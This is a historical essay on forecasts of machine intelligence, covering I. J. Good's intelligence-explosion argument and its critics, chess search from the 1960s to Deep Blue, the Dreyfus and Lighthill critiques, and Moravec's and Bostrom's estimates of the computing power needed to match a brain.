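Single switches had become fast much earlier, and by 1962 Halacy was already writing about switching in billionths of a second. But a signal in a computer may have to pass through several switches, and along the wires between them, between one clock pulse and the next. Even light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and the Cray-1 was more than two and a half metres across at the base. Forecasts of when whole computers would reach a given speed were therefore bound to be too early if they were based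 on the fastest switches.

Whether the millionfold speed advantage also came late depends on how fast a nerve cell is assumed to fire. At Good's figure of a thousand firings a second, the Cray-1 was only 80,000 times faster than a nerve cell. Von Neumann's cycle of fifteen thousandths of a second gives about 67 firings a second, which means the Cray-1 had already passed Good's millionfold advantage in 1976, at 1.2 million times faster.

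Supercomputers later became parallel because adding processors had become an easier way to gain speed than making each one faster, not because brains are parallel. Bell reports that the largest machines went from 64 linked computers in 1983 to more than three million processing units in 2013. This is about as many units as Good had in mind, but extra units help only when the work can be divided. By Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, if a thousandth of a job has to be done one step at a time, no number of processors can finish it more than a thousand times faster than one. An ultraparallel machine therefore still benefits from fast parts, even though Good's calculation showed that a fast serial machine would probably not be enough.

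### From better machines to an explosion

Even if all of Good's hardware had arrived on time, the explosion would still depend on his fourth step, the claim that a machine able to design better machines must start a rapid and continuing rise. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind such claims lack adequate support. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten had made a more specific objection in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He singled out Good's word "unquestionably" and asked what would happen if each improvement in intelligence helped less than the one before.

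Felten's example was computer chess. For more than thirty years, the hardware and methods of chess programs had improved exponentially, while their Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, had risen in a nearly straight line. He argued that if designing machines is like this, more and more intelligence would go into each new design, but the machines would improve only steadily. He added that if intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time T it will be roughly proportional to T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

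The conclusion from the chess example depends on how skill is measured, though. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. The odds rise to 3.2 to 1 at 200 points and 10 to 1 at 400. Each equal step in rating multiplies the odds by the same number, so linear growth in Elo rating is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows which scale is right for the ability to design machines. Felten said that we can't know whether machine design resembles chess, only that he found it very plausible. This uncertainty is enough to reject Good's "unquestionably", but it does not rule out an explosion.

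Yudkowsky had already recast the question as how much additional thinking a machine gets back from the thinking it invests in improving itself. Like Good in 1959, he took a comparison from nuclear physics, but he used the engineers' number k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a uranium pile. The number of neutrons keeps growing only if k is above 1.

The table uses invented numbers to show what this means for a series of machines, each of which designs the next. The first machine has an ability of 100 and designs one with an ability of 110, a gain of 10. The ratio k is each gain divided by the previous one. The middle column follows Felten's formula, in which each gain is proportional to the logarithm of the designer's ability.

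| Generation | Each gain is half the last (k = 0.5) | Felten's logarithmic rule | Each gain is 1.1 times the last (k = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 119 | 152 | 161 |
| 10 | 120 | 208 | 259 |
| 50 | 120 | 734 | 11,739 |

In every column, each machine designs a better one, as Good's third step requires. With k at 0.5, ability never gets past 120. Under Felten's rule, ability keeps rising, but after fifty generations it is only a little above the 600 that equal gains of 10 would produce. Only the last column looks like an explosion, and not right away. After two generations the last two columns differ by a single point, so someone watching the first few improvements could hardly tell which kind of growth had begun.

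Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and he did not claim that history settles the value of k. Chess seemed to show diminishing returns, but he thought human evolution did not: the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans had not taken ten times as long as the step before it. He thought an explosion was likely enough to take seriously, mainly because a machine could use its discoveries to build itself a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do.

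The speed of growth also depends on how long each generation takes. Felten pointed out that a savings account at one per cent interest grows exponentially without making anyone rich. In the first uranium pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. The neutrons doubled every two minutes because a few of them appeared only after a delay. According to Yudkowsky, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same ratio if none had been delayed. For machines, the delay is the time needed to design, build and test each successor, and Good did not say how long that would be.

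In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly AI software would improve if AI systems did all the research on it. Progress speeds up when r, the return on research effort, is above 1, because the growing amount of research then outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. From the average of the underlying figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling in software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the first nine would take 17 months in total.

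If each doubling instead took longer than the last by the same proportion, nine doublings would take almost thirteen years. The evidence doesn't yet rule this out, because the range of plausible values for r extends well below 1 in two of the three research areas. The formula also cannot hold forever. If every doubling took 76 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into less than nineteen months. Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must stop the process before then, and that too little computing power for experiments, or training runs that take months, could slow it much sooner.

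Yudkowsky did not expect faster components to matter much, though they could shorten some of those delays. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research. By 2013 he thought most of the gains would come from better algorithms, which a machine could rewrite without waiting for a new chip factory. Processors had hardly become faster at running sequential steps since 2004. By his figures, they could run more than a billion such steps a second, while a nerve cell could fire about a hundred times a second, making processors about ten million times as fast.

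## Chess, search and the passing of the predicted dates, 1965–1997

Chess shows how little extra speed can help a program that has to search. Each additional move the program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must examine by the number of legal moves in each. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and it soon exceeds any gain in speed.

### Four moves for a million times the speed

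An average chess position offers about 30 legal moves and an average draughts position about seven, on the figures that Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, treated as plausible. Looking n single moves ahead, where a single move is one player's turn, therefore means examining about 30ⁿ lines of play in chess. If a machine can get through P lines in the time allowed, then 30ⁿ = P, which gives:

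n = log P ÷ log 30

A machine a million times faster gets through a million times as many lines, so the extra look-ahead is:

log 1,000,000 ÷ log 30 = 6 ÷ 1.477 ≈ 4.1 single moves

With 35 legal moves per position, another common estimate, a program that searches every move could look about 3.9 single moves further ahead on a machine a million times faster. A program that could see five single moves ahead on the slower machine would see about nine on the faster one. Papert quotes an estimate of 10¹²⁰ paths through a complete game. Searching them all on the faster machine would take as long as searching 10¹¹⁴ on the slower one.

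Programmers can roughly double the gain with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits it to Newell and Simon, and also to John McCarthy, Samuel and Alexander Brudno, who invented it independently. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the two sides level, then tries a second move and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop the second move without examining the other 29 replies, because that one reply already makes the move worse than the first. The program still chooses a move as good as a full search to the same depth would find. If it always happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to search only about the square root of the full number of lines, as though each position had 5.5 legal moves instead of 30.

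| Search | Choices at each step | Extra steps from a millionfold gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Go | About 250 | 2.5 |
| Chess | 30 | 4.1 |
| Draughts | 7 | 7.1 |
| Chess with the best possible pruning | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Chess, if a program could safely consider only three moves per position | 3 | 12.6 |

The fewer choices a program has to consider, the further a faster machine takes it.

### Dreyfus checks the predictions

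By the mid-1960s, the ten years Simon had allowed for a computer to become chess champion were nearly over. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared Simon's predictions with the actual results on behalf of RAND, where Newell and Shaw had done much of their work. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its work on artificial intelligence.

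Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, although a computer was predicted to win the championship within two years. He was also unimpressed by the progress towards an important new theorem. A geometry program had proved the elementary theorem that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. A reviewer praised it for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years, but Pappus had published the same proof around AD 300.

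Dreyfus found a similar pattern in machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years. Programmers had an early success with an easy part of the problem, made confident forecasts, and then hit unexpected difficulties. He compared their idea of progress to that of a man who climbs a tree and believes he is on his way to the moon.

Dreyfus based his explanation on what chess players report about their own thinking. In one transcript, a player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through the moves that might win it, which he called "counting out". He argued that the player could not have found the rook by counting out, because good players consider fewer than a hundred positions when choosing a move. In his view, they must have a vague awareness of the whole board that draws their attention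 to the promising part, much as someone looking for a friend is vaguely aware of all the faces in a crowd. Programs could only count out, so they did well until the number of possibilities grew too large.

He divided intelligent activity into four areas. Digital computers could manage simple association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as draughts and elementary logic. They could do only a little in complex formal systems, such as chess, and nothing in areas without fixed rules, such as ordinary language. Progress there would require a completely different kind of computer.

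Dreyfus also compared the Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 of 52 test theorems, with a program by the logician Hao Wang that had proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Wang's program used a systematic method that suited the problem, without any rules of thumb. A better method had again done what extra speed could not, though it was not the kind that Simon and his colleagues had been promoting.

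### The reply from MIT

Papert, a mathematician at MIT, thought Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong. Dreyfus had written that a draughts program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves deep, and he used this to explain why draughts was easier for machines than chess. Papert showed that such a search was impossible. Even with only five legal moves per position, twenty single moves produce 95 trillion lines, which would take three years to search at a million lines a second. Draughts programs, like chess programs, had to search selectively, so the two games differed only in degree.

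Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the puny machines of the first decade, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do better.

He had also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program had beaten Dreyfus soundly. Dreyfus objected that his remark about amateur chess described the programs of the time and was not a prediction. That was a fair account of the remark, but he had also written that machines were near the limit of what they could do.

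In January 1968, two months after Simon's deadline, Papert described Greenblatt's program as playing creditable tournament chess. Simple programs of the period looked about six single moves ahead. With 30 possible moves in each position, a full search to that depth covers 729 million lines, so programmers added a routine that picked out the plausible moves. Considering only seven moves in each position reduces the number of lines to about 118,000, but the routine could discard the best move. To reduce this risk, Greenblatt had his program consider every legal move at the first few levels and progressively fewer at deeper levels.

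Later reviewers have mostly sided with Dreyfus. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be weak but judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. *AI prediction case study 2*, part of a review of past forecasts by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, finds Dreyfus's accuracy all the more impressive because he had no background in the field.

Dreyfus's claim about digital computers has done much worse. Muehlhauser reads it charitably, as a claim about digital computers programmed with the methods of the day, but Dreyfus wrote that progress would need machines of "an entirely different sort". AlphaZero runs on digital computers and learned chess by playing against itself. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), it may do something like the zeroing in that Dreyfus described, although it still considers several orders of magnitude more positions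 than a human expert.

### The explosion as a general diagnosis

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked for an independent view of artificial intelligence from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked in other fields. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Good. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by other scientists.

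Lighthill found that most people in the field were disappointed with its first 25 years. He identified one general cause, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to group its items grows explosively, as the number of word groups did in Good's 1965 paper. According to Lighthill, people who had tried to prove theorems by general methods now said the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

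Lighthill concluded that programs worked well only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one problem. He saw this as a serious setback for anyone who hoped for general machine intelligence, because the intelligence was coming from people. He also quoted forecasts from letters that respected scientists had sent him, including a general-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He suggested checking how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these. British academics and funding bodies lost confidence in the field for almost a decade because of the report.

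McCarthy, who led artificial intelligence research at Stanford, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

McCarthy was right that researchers already knew about the problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had calculated in the 1950s that exhaustive search for their proofs could take hundreds of years. But researchers had not solved the problem, and Lighthill's evidence that general methods had failed was sound. His inference that people must always supply the knowledge was weaker, because Samuel's draughts program had been adjusting its own weights for years.

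In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, printed in 1976, Newell and Simon defined the task of intelligence as averting the constant threat of exponential growth in search. If each step offers B choices, a search D steps deep has Bᴰ branches, and an intelligent system uses what it knows to keep B small.

They illustrated this with the equation 7X + 4 = 3X + 24. A crude program could try one number after another until one worked, and a faster machine would try more numbers. A better program compares the equation with the form of the answer, which is X alone on one side. It subtracts 3X and then 4 from both sides and divides by 4 to get X = 5, which takes three steps with no branches.

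Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of searching a system does is no measure of its intelligence. Chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, but grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They warned against relying on even the biggest and fastest computers to make up for a program's lack of knowledge. They wrote that theory did not rule out good chess by brute force, but experience had made it look much less promising.

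This is almost the opposite of the speed criterion. It also fits Simon's 1957 forecasts, which he had based on better programs. But the computer that eventually beat the world champion relied heavily on the approach that he and Newell had advised against.

### From Levy's bet to Deep Blue

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several computer scientists that no computer would beat him within ten years. McCarthy, one of them, stood to lose £250. In his reply to Lighthill, he wrote that master-level chess would probably require programs to recognise general patterns on the board, and that he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised if programs were still playing like experienced amateurs in 1978.

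The match took place that August. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, reported that a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University won one game and drew another, but Levy won the match and the bet by a narrower margin than he had expected. An earlier version of the program had won the Minnesota Open the year before and earned a rating in the expert range.

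Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford, attributed much of this success to the computer, a CDC Cyber 176 that carried out 14 million instructions a second, about ten times as fast as the machines that earlier chess programs had used. By the same logarithm, a tenfold gain in speed lets a program look only 0.7 of a move further ahead, or 1.4 with the best pruning. In a close game, looking one move further can reveal a threat that the program would otherwise miss.

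IBM's Deep Blue took the same approach much further, with custom chips built only to search and evaluate chess positions. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, won their 1996 match even though Deep Blue, with 256 of these chips, examined 100 million positions a second. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the July 1997 issue of *BYTE*, calculated that this was 33 million times as fast as Kasparov, which implies that he examined about three positions a second.

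This was a very direct test of the speed criterion. Chess suited computers, engineers had built the machine to play it, and both sides had the same task. The machine had 33 times the millionfold speed advantage that people had talked about around 1960, and it lost. If both sides had searched every line equally thoroughly, the machine's speed would have let it look five single moves further ahead than Kasparov, or about ten with the best pruning. Kasparov made up for the difference by knowing which lines to ignore.

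Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by three and a half points to two and a half. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but doubling the speed extends the search by only a fifth of a move, or two-fifths with the best pruning. Speed alone is therefore unlikely to explain the different result. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu, who designed the chips, called speed "secondary" though still important. He thought a desktop computer with a single newer chip, examining about 30 million positions a second, might be able to beat the world champion. That is less than a third of Deep Blue's speed when it lost in 1996.

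Over the longer run, though, speed mattered a great deal. The *BYTE* article reports that Deep Blue and its predecessors had become 4,000 times faster since 1985, which by the same formula adds between 2.4 and 4.9 single moves of search depth. The first of these machines was already much faster than a person but could not come close to beating a world champion. Exponential growth in speed steadily increased the depth of search, which after enough years was sufficient to win. Newell and Simon had underestimated brute force, and McCarthy's patterns turned out not to be essential for beating the best human player.

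Chess suited this approach unusually well. The rules determine every legal move, so a program can list all its options. It can score a position roughly by counting pieces and weighing a few other features, and searching a few moves further will often correct a mistaken score. Translation has no such list of possible next sentences, and no equivalent of checkmate to show that the result is good. Faster computers help much less even in Go, whose rules are as clear as those of chess, because it offers far more moves and its positions are harder to score.

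Deep Blue's success also counted against the expectation of some early researchers that great chess playing would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. It played better than any person, but it could not read a newspaper or recognise a chessboard on a table. Simon's most famous prediction had come true thirty years late, without bringing machines noticeably closer to the wider abilities he had forecast in the same talk.

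### What existed when each date fell due

The table compares the main dated forecasts with what machines could do at the time. Good's last date for an ultraintelligent machine, "c. 1994 ± 10" (1984 to 2004), comes from a 1970 paper on the social effects of computers, which Muehlhauser quotes. The entries for 1978 and 1980 draw on Moravec's description of programs in 1978.

| Forecast | Due | What existed | Result |
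|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1967 | Greenblatt's program, a creditable tournament player | Missed; came true in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | Programs that proved known theorems | Missed |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics admire | 1967 | Experimental compositions | Missed, though critics may differ |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories written as programs | 1967 | Some influential computer models | "Most" was wrong |
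| Good (1962): a baby Newton, then an explosion | 1978 | Chess at expert level; programs that could tell whether a screw was on the end of a shaft | Missed |
| Simon (1960): any work a person can do | 1980 | Programs that understood simplified typed English on narrow subjects, or about a hundred spoken words | Missed |
| Good (1959): a really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Useful programs for narrow jobs | Missed |
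| Gordon and Helmer's panel: over 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | No machine that could understand the questions | Missed |
| Minsky (1967): few areas of intellect beyond machines | About 1992–1997 | A chess champion with no other abilities | Missed |
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine | End of the century | None | Missed |
| Good (1970): an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | None | Missed |

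Good's 1959 forecast came closest to partial success. In the 1980s companies began to use expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that one of them, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' orders, was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The program was useful, but it was not an artificial brain and could not design its successor. Good had thought that machines would probably not be really useful until they were close to the critical size, but they became useful at one job after another with no sign of an explosion. The outcome looked more like his 1962 fallback, in which machines would be merely fantastically useful.

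His predicted date also moved two years later for every year that passed. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 16 years, and in 1970 he expected the machine in 24, so the date went from 1978 to 1994. He gave no margin in 1962 but allowed ten years either way in 1970, and even the end of that range, 2004, was too early.

Simon and Newell were partly right about psychology. Lighthill, a critic of AI research, thought that computer models had given psychologists a new set of attitudes to their problems and helped them rule out theories that could not work. The prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem was not met until at least 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Mathematicians would have to judge whether that result counts as important.

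Simon did not think he had anything to apologise for. In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in an equivalent position, he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

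He did not explain in the email what the success was. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later studied under Simon at Carnegie Mellon, recalled laughing when he first heard the chess prediction, because nothing in the published program suggested even master-level play. When they discussed it later, Simon always said that such predictions mattered because they galvanised a field towards its goals. Berliner also says, in a recollection reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, that Simon rooted for the computers from then on, even though Deep Blue did not play in the human style that had interested him.

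Simon predicted in 1957 that the chess goal would be reached within ten years, but it took forty. He was therefore wrong about the timing, the one part of the forecast that could be checked. The prediction did work as a way of setting goals, though that was little help to anyone in 1957 who wanted to know how long they had to wait.

### How widely people shared the optimism

Simon and Minsky were better known than their colleagues, and their confidence was not typical. Muehlhauser reports the earliest survey he could find, in which the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972 when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. They worked in or close to the field. Their answers, which add up to 101 because of rounding, were:

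- within 20 years: 27 per cent
- in 20 to 50 years: 32 per cent
- in more than 50 years: 42 per cent

The first group, about 18 people, had proved wrong by 1992. The largest group expected to wait until after 2022. The survey did not ask how confident anyone was, so a respondent who ticked "more than 50 years" might have been almost certain or only slightly inclined towards that answer. The survey also came after 15 years of disappointments, and the same people might have answered differently in 1960.

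Some people doubted the predictions at the time, too. At the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke, Minsky said it still seemed possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s machine, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. He was willing to bet that it could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce was not a computer specialist, and Minsky and McCarthy both kept their views.

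Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers often exaggerate it. They quote Simon's twenty-year prediction without the passage about the jobs people would keep, or they quote the *Life* interview that Minsky disowned. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems.

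In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a more general pattern. From a collection of 257 published predictions, they took the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level artificial intelligence and reduced each to a single year. More than a third of the 95 put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts agreed with each other no more than non-experts did, and forecasts that had already failed looked much like those still open. Simon's forecast of 20 years falls in the 15-to-25-year range, as do Good's forecasts of 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970.

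Reducing a forecast to one year discards the forecaster's uncertainty, which in Good's 1959 forecast ranged from 13 to 30 years. The choice of forecasts is a bigger problem. Muehlhauser examined 65 from a version of the same collection and found that 46 came from just three sources: the earliest researchers, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. He also found that secondary sources had often misreported the originals. Most early papers on artificial intelligence gave no date, and people who expected a long wait had less reason to publish one. The study is good evidence that published dates deserve little trust, but weaker evidence of what researchers in general believed.

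The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated the growth of computer power to the point where it would match an estimate for the human brain.

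## From arithmetic speed to the computing power of a brain, 1976–2012

Moravec thought that comparing arithmetic speeds meant measuring the brain by one of the things it does worst. He preferred brain-equivalent computing power, an estimate of the total operation rate a computer would need to do what a human brain does. By this measure, he judged computers a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match people at tasks the human nervous system is specially wired for, such as seeing (*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec 1978).

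### Why arithmetic is a poor measure of a brain

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) explained that people do paperwork with skills that evolved for other purposes. They recognise written symbols as their ancestors recognised berries and mushrooms, and handle a pencil much as those ancestors handled a hunting stick. Missing one digit can ruin a whole calculation, which makes it a more serious mistake than dropping one berry. The alertness that kept those ancestors alive also gets in the way, because a clerk has to ignore the feel of the chair, noise down the hall and family worries. Moravec concluded that clerical work is hard mostly because people have to suppress other mental activity, which a mechanical calculator with a few cogwheels doesn't have to do.

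We can estimate how little of the brain's capacity shows up in a sum. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the brain's total operation rate at about 100 trillion a second and a person's ability to do general calculation at less than one instruction a second. Eckert's figure of ten seconds to add two ten-digit numbers gives an even lower rate, a tenth of a sum per second:

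100,000,000,000,000 operations ÷ 0.1 sums = 1,000,000,000,000,000

A person's arithmetic speed is therefore about a quadrillion times lower than Moravec's estimate for their brain. Adding ten-digit numbers takes more than one elementary operation, but if it took a hundred, the gap would still be a factor of ten trillion. The IBM 7090, which added about two million times faster than a person, was 480 million times slower than Moravec's estimate for a brain.

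In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa, which later became known as Moravec's paradox. In the original passage, quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he called it "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Erdil (2024) gives an example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

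Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to develop perception and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. Good had made a similar argument in 1962, when he expected that reaching a lizard's intelligence would be the main problem. Moravec later compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power was slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were the lowlands, chess and proving theorems the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the mountain peaks.

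The paradox is a less reliable guide to what machines will learn next. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but researchers seldom discuss such cases. They concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Rejecting arithmetic as a measure of the brain takes much less evidence, because machines could already multiply millions of times faster than people when they still could not recognise a cat.

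### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed a task that brains do well and that programmers also understood. He chose the first stage of vision, which takes place in the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. His 1998 calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on one patch of the image and signals differences in light that indicate an edge or a movement, so each image requires a million detections.
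2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second, or 10¹⁴.

Von Neumann had compared the parts of brains and machines. Moravec compared the work they did, so he did not have to decide whether a pulse or its arrival at a synapse counts as one operation. The first three steps also rest on programs that existed.

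The fourth step is much less secure. Moravec scaled up by volume instead of by the number of nerve cells. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million nerve cells and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so counting cells would have lowered his estimate to a trillion instructions a second. He had counted cells in *Mind Children* and got ten trillion. He switched to volume because brain cells tend to be much larger than retinal cells, which makes sense only if larger cells do correspondingly more work. With the 1998 figures, the average brain cell would have to do a hundred times as much work as a retinal cell.

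The estimate also allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each nerve cell. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real cell, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand cells does together. Programmers had written such programs for detecting edges, but they couldn't do the same for most of the brain because nobody knew what each group of cells was computing.

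Moravec thought chess supported his figure. He rated Deep Blue's chess hardware at three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and suggested that Kasparov might apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate evidence for Kasparov's efficiency, so the chess comparison adds very little support for his figure.

### Forecasts of when computers would catch up

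Moravec had first made the comparison as a graduate student at Stanford, using a different method. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) assumed that the brain has 40 billion nerve cells, each able to change state a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion changes a second. This is the same kind of calculation as Good's in 1965, but with eight times as many cells. Moravec put the PDP-10, the usual computer in artificial intelligence laboratories, at no more than about ten million changes a second. These figures give a ratio of four million, which he described as about a million.

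Moravec then worked out when a million PDP-10s would be affordable. A slightly less powerful machine cost about $1,000 in 1976, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. He expected mass production of microprocessors to cut prices a hundredfold in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold cut in the five years after that. With this thousandfold reduction, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million machines by 1986.

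In 1978 Moravec left out the expected burst and used only the long-term rate. He calculated that enough supercomputers to match a person would cost a hundred billion dollars at the prices of the time, the same amount Good had allowed in 1965 for imitating a brain cell by cell. Twenty years of price cuts at the usual rate would reduce this ten-thousandfold, to $10 million, just before the end of the century. This predicted date was about twelve years later, and the predicted price ten times higher, than those he had given two years before. Moravec also predicted truly smart machines by 2010, but he based that on a parallel between the stages of evolution and the history of electronics.

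In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay in *Time*, the physicist Robert Jastrow expected computers to catch up sooner. He wrote that computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946, and that silicon intelligence would begin to match the human brain in compactness and reasoning power in the 1990s. The essay's argument from growth gives no figure for the brain, but at that rate computers would become about 75 times more powerful from 1978 to 1993, so he could have had a gap of roughly that size in mind. If computers were a million times behind, as Moravec calculated, catching up would take six tenfold increases, or 48 years, until 2026.

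Moravec's early dates also assumed that researchers would get the hardware. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had first hoped for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and then for one like those of the weapons laboratories. Neither happened, and the computers available for artificial intelligence and robotics stayed at about a million instructions a second until 1990. As prices fell, researchers bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. Laboratories had used million-dollar machines in the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s they could get the same power from workstations costing tens of thousands of dollars.

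He therefore began to forecast when computers as powerful as the brain would be cheap. In the 1988 book he expected a $10,000 computer to perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. To get there from the workstations of the mid-1980s, the power available for a given price would have to double roughly every 18 months to two years. In 1998 he raised the requirement to 100 trillion but kept a similar date, because computers were improving faster. Capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would match the brain's power in the 2020s.

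This date depends heavily on the doubling time. Personal computers managed a little over 100 million instructions a second in 1997, so they had to become about a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings:

- at 12 months each, 20 years, which gives 2017
- at 18 months each, 30 years, which gives 2027
- at 24 months each, 40 years, which gives 2037

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he wrote in 1997, set out a range for the brain as well as for the growth rate. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as the lower figure. For the upper one he counted signals at every synapse:

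10¹¹ nerve cells × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of nerve cells often fire together and so duplicate each other's work. He also saw no reason why the retina should be less efficient than the rest of the brain. If anything, he expected evolution to have made it more efficient, in which case Moravec's method would overestimate the computing power of the whole brain.

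The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Supercomputers had to double in speed about six times to reach 10¹⁴, and Bostrom thought they would get there between 2004 and 2008. He expected them to reach the upper figure between 2015 and 2024. Those years fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes a little over 17 doublings. The doublings would end in 2015 if each took 12 months, and around the beginning of 2024 if each took 18.

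| Forecast | Power needed to match a brain | Growth assumed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About a million PDP-10s | Prices fall a hundredfold in five years, then tenfold in five | 1986, for $1 million |
| Jastrow, 1978 | No figure | Power rises tenfold every eight years | 1990s |
| Moravec, 1978 | About a million PDP-10s | Prices fall tenfold every five years | By 2000, for $10 million |
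| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second | Past price trend; a doubling about every 18 to 24 months | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
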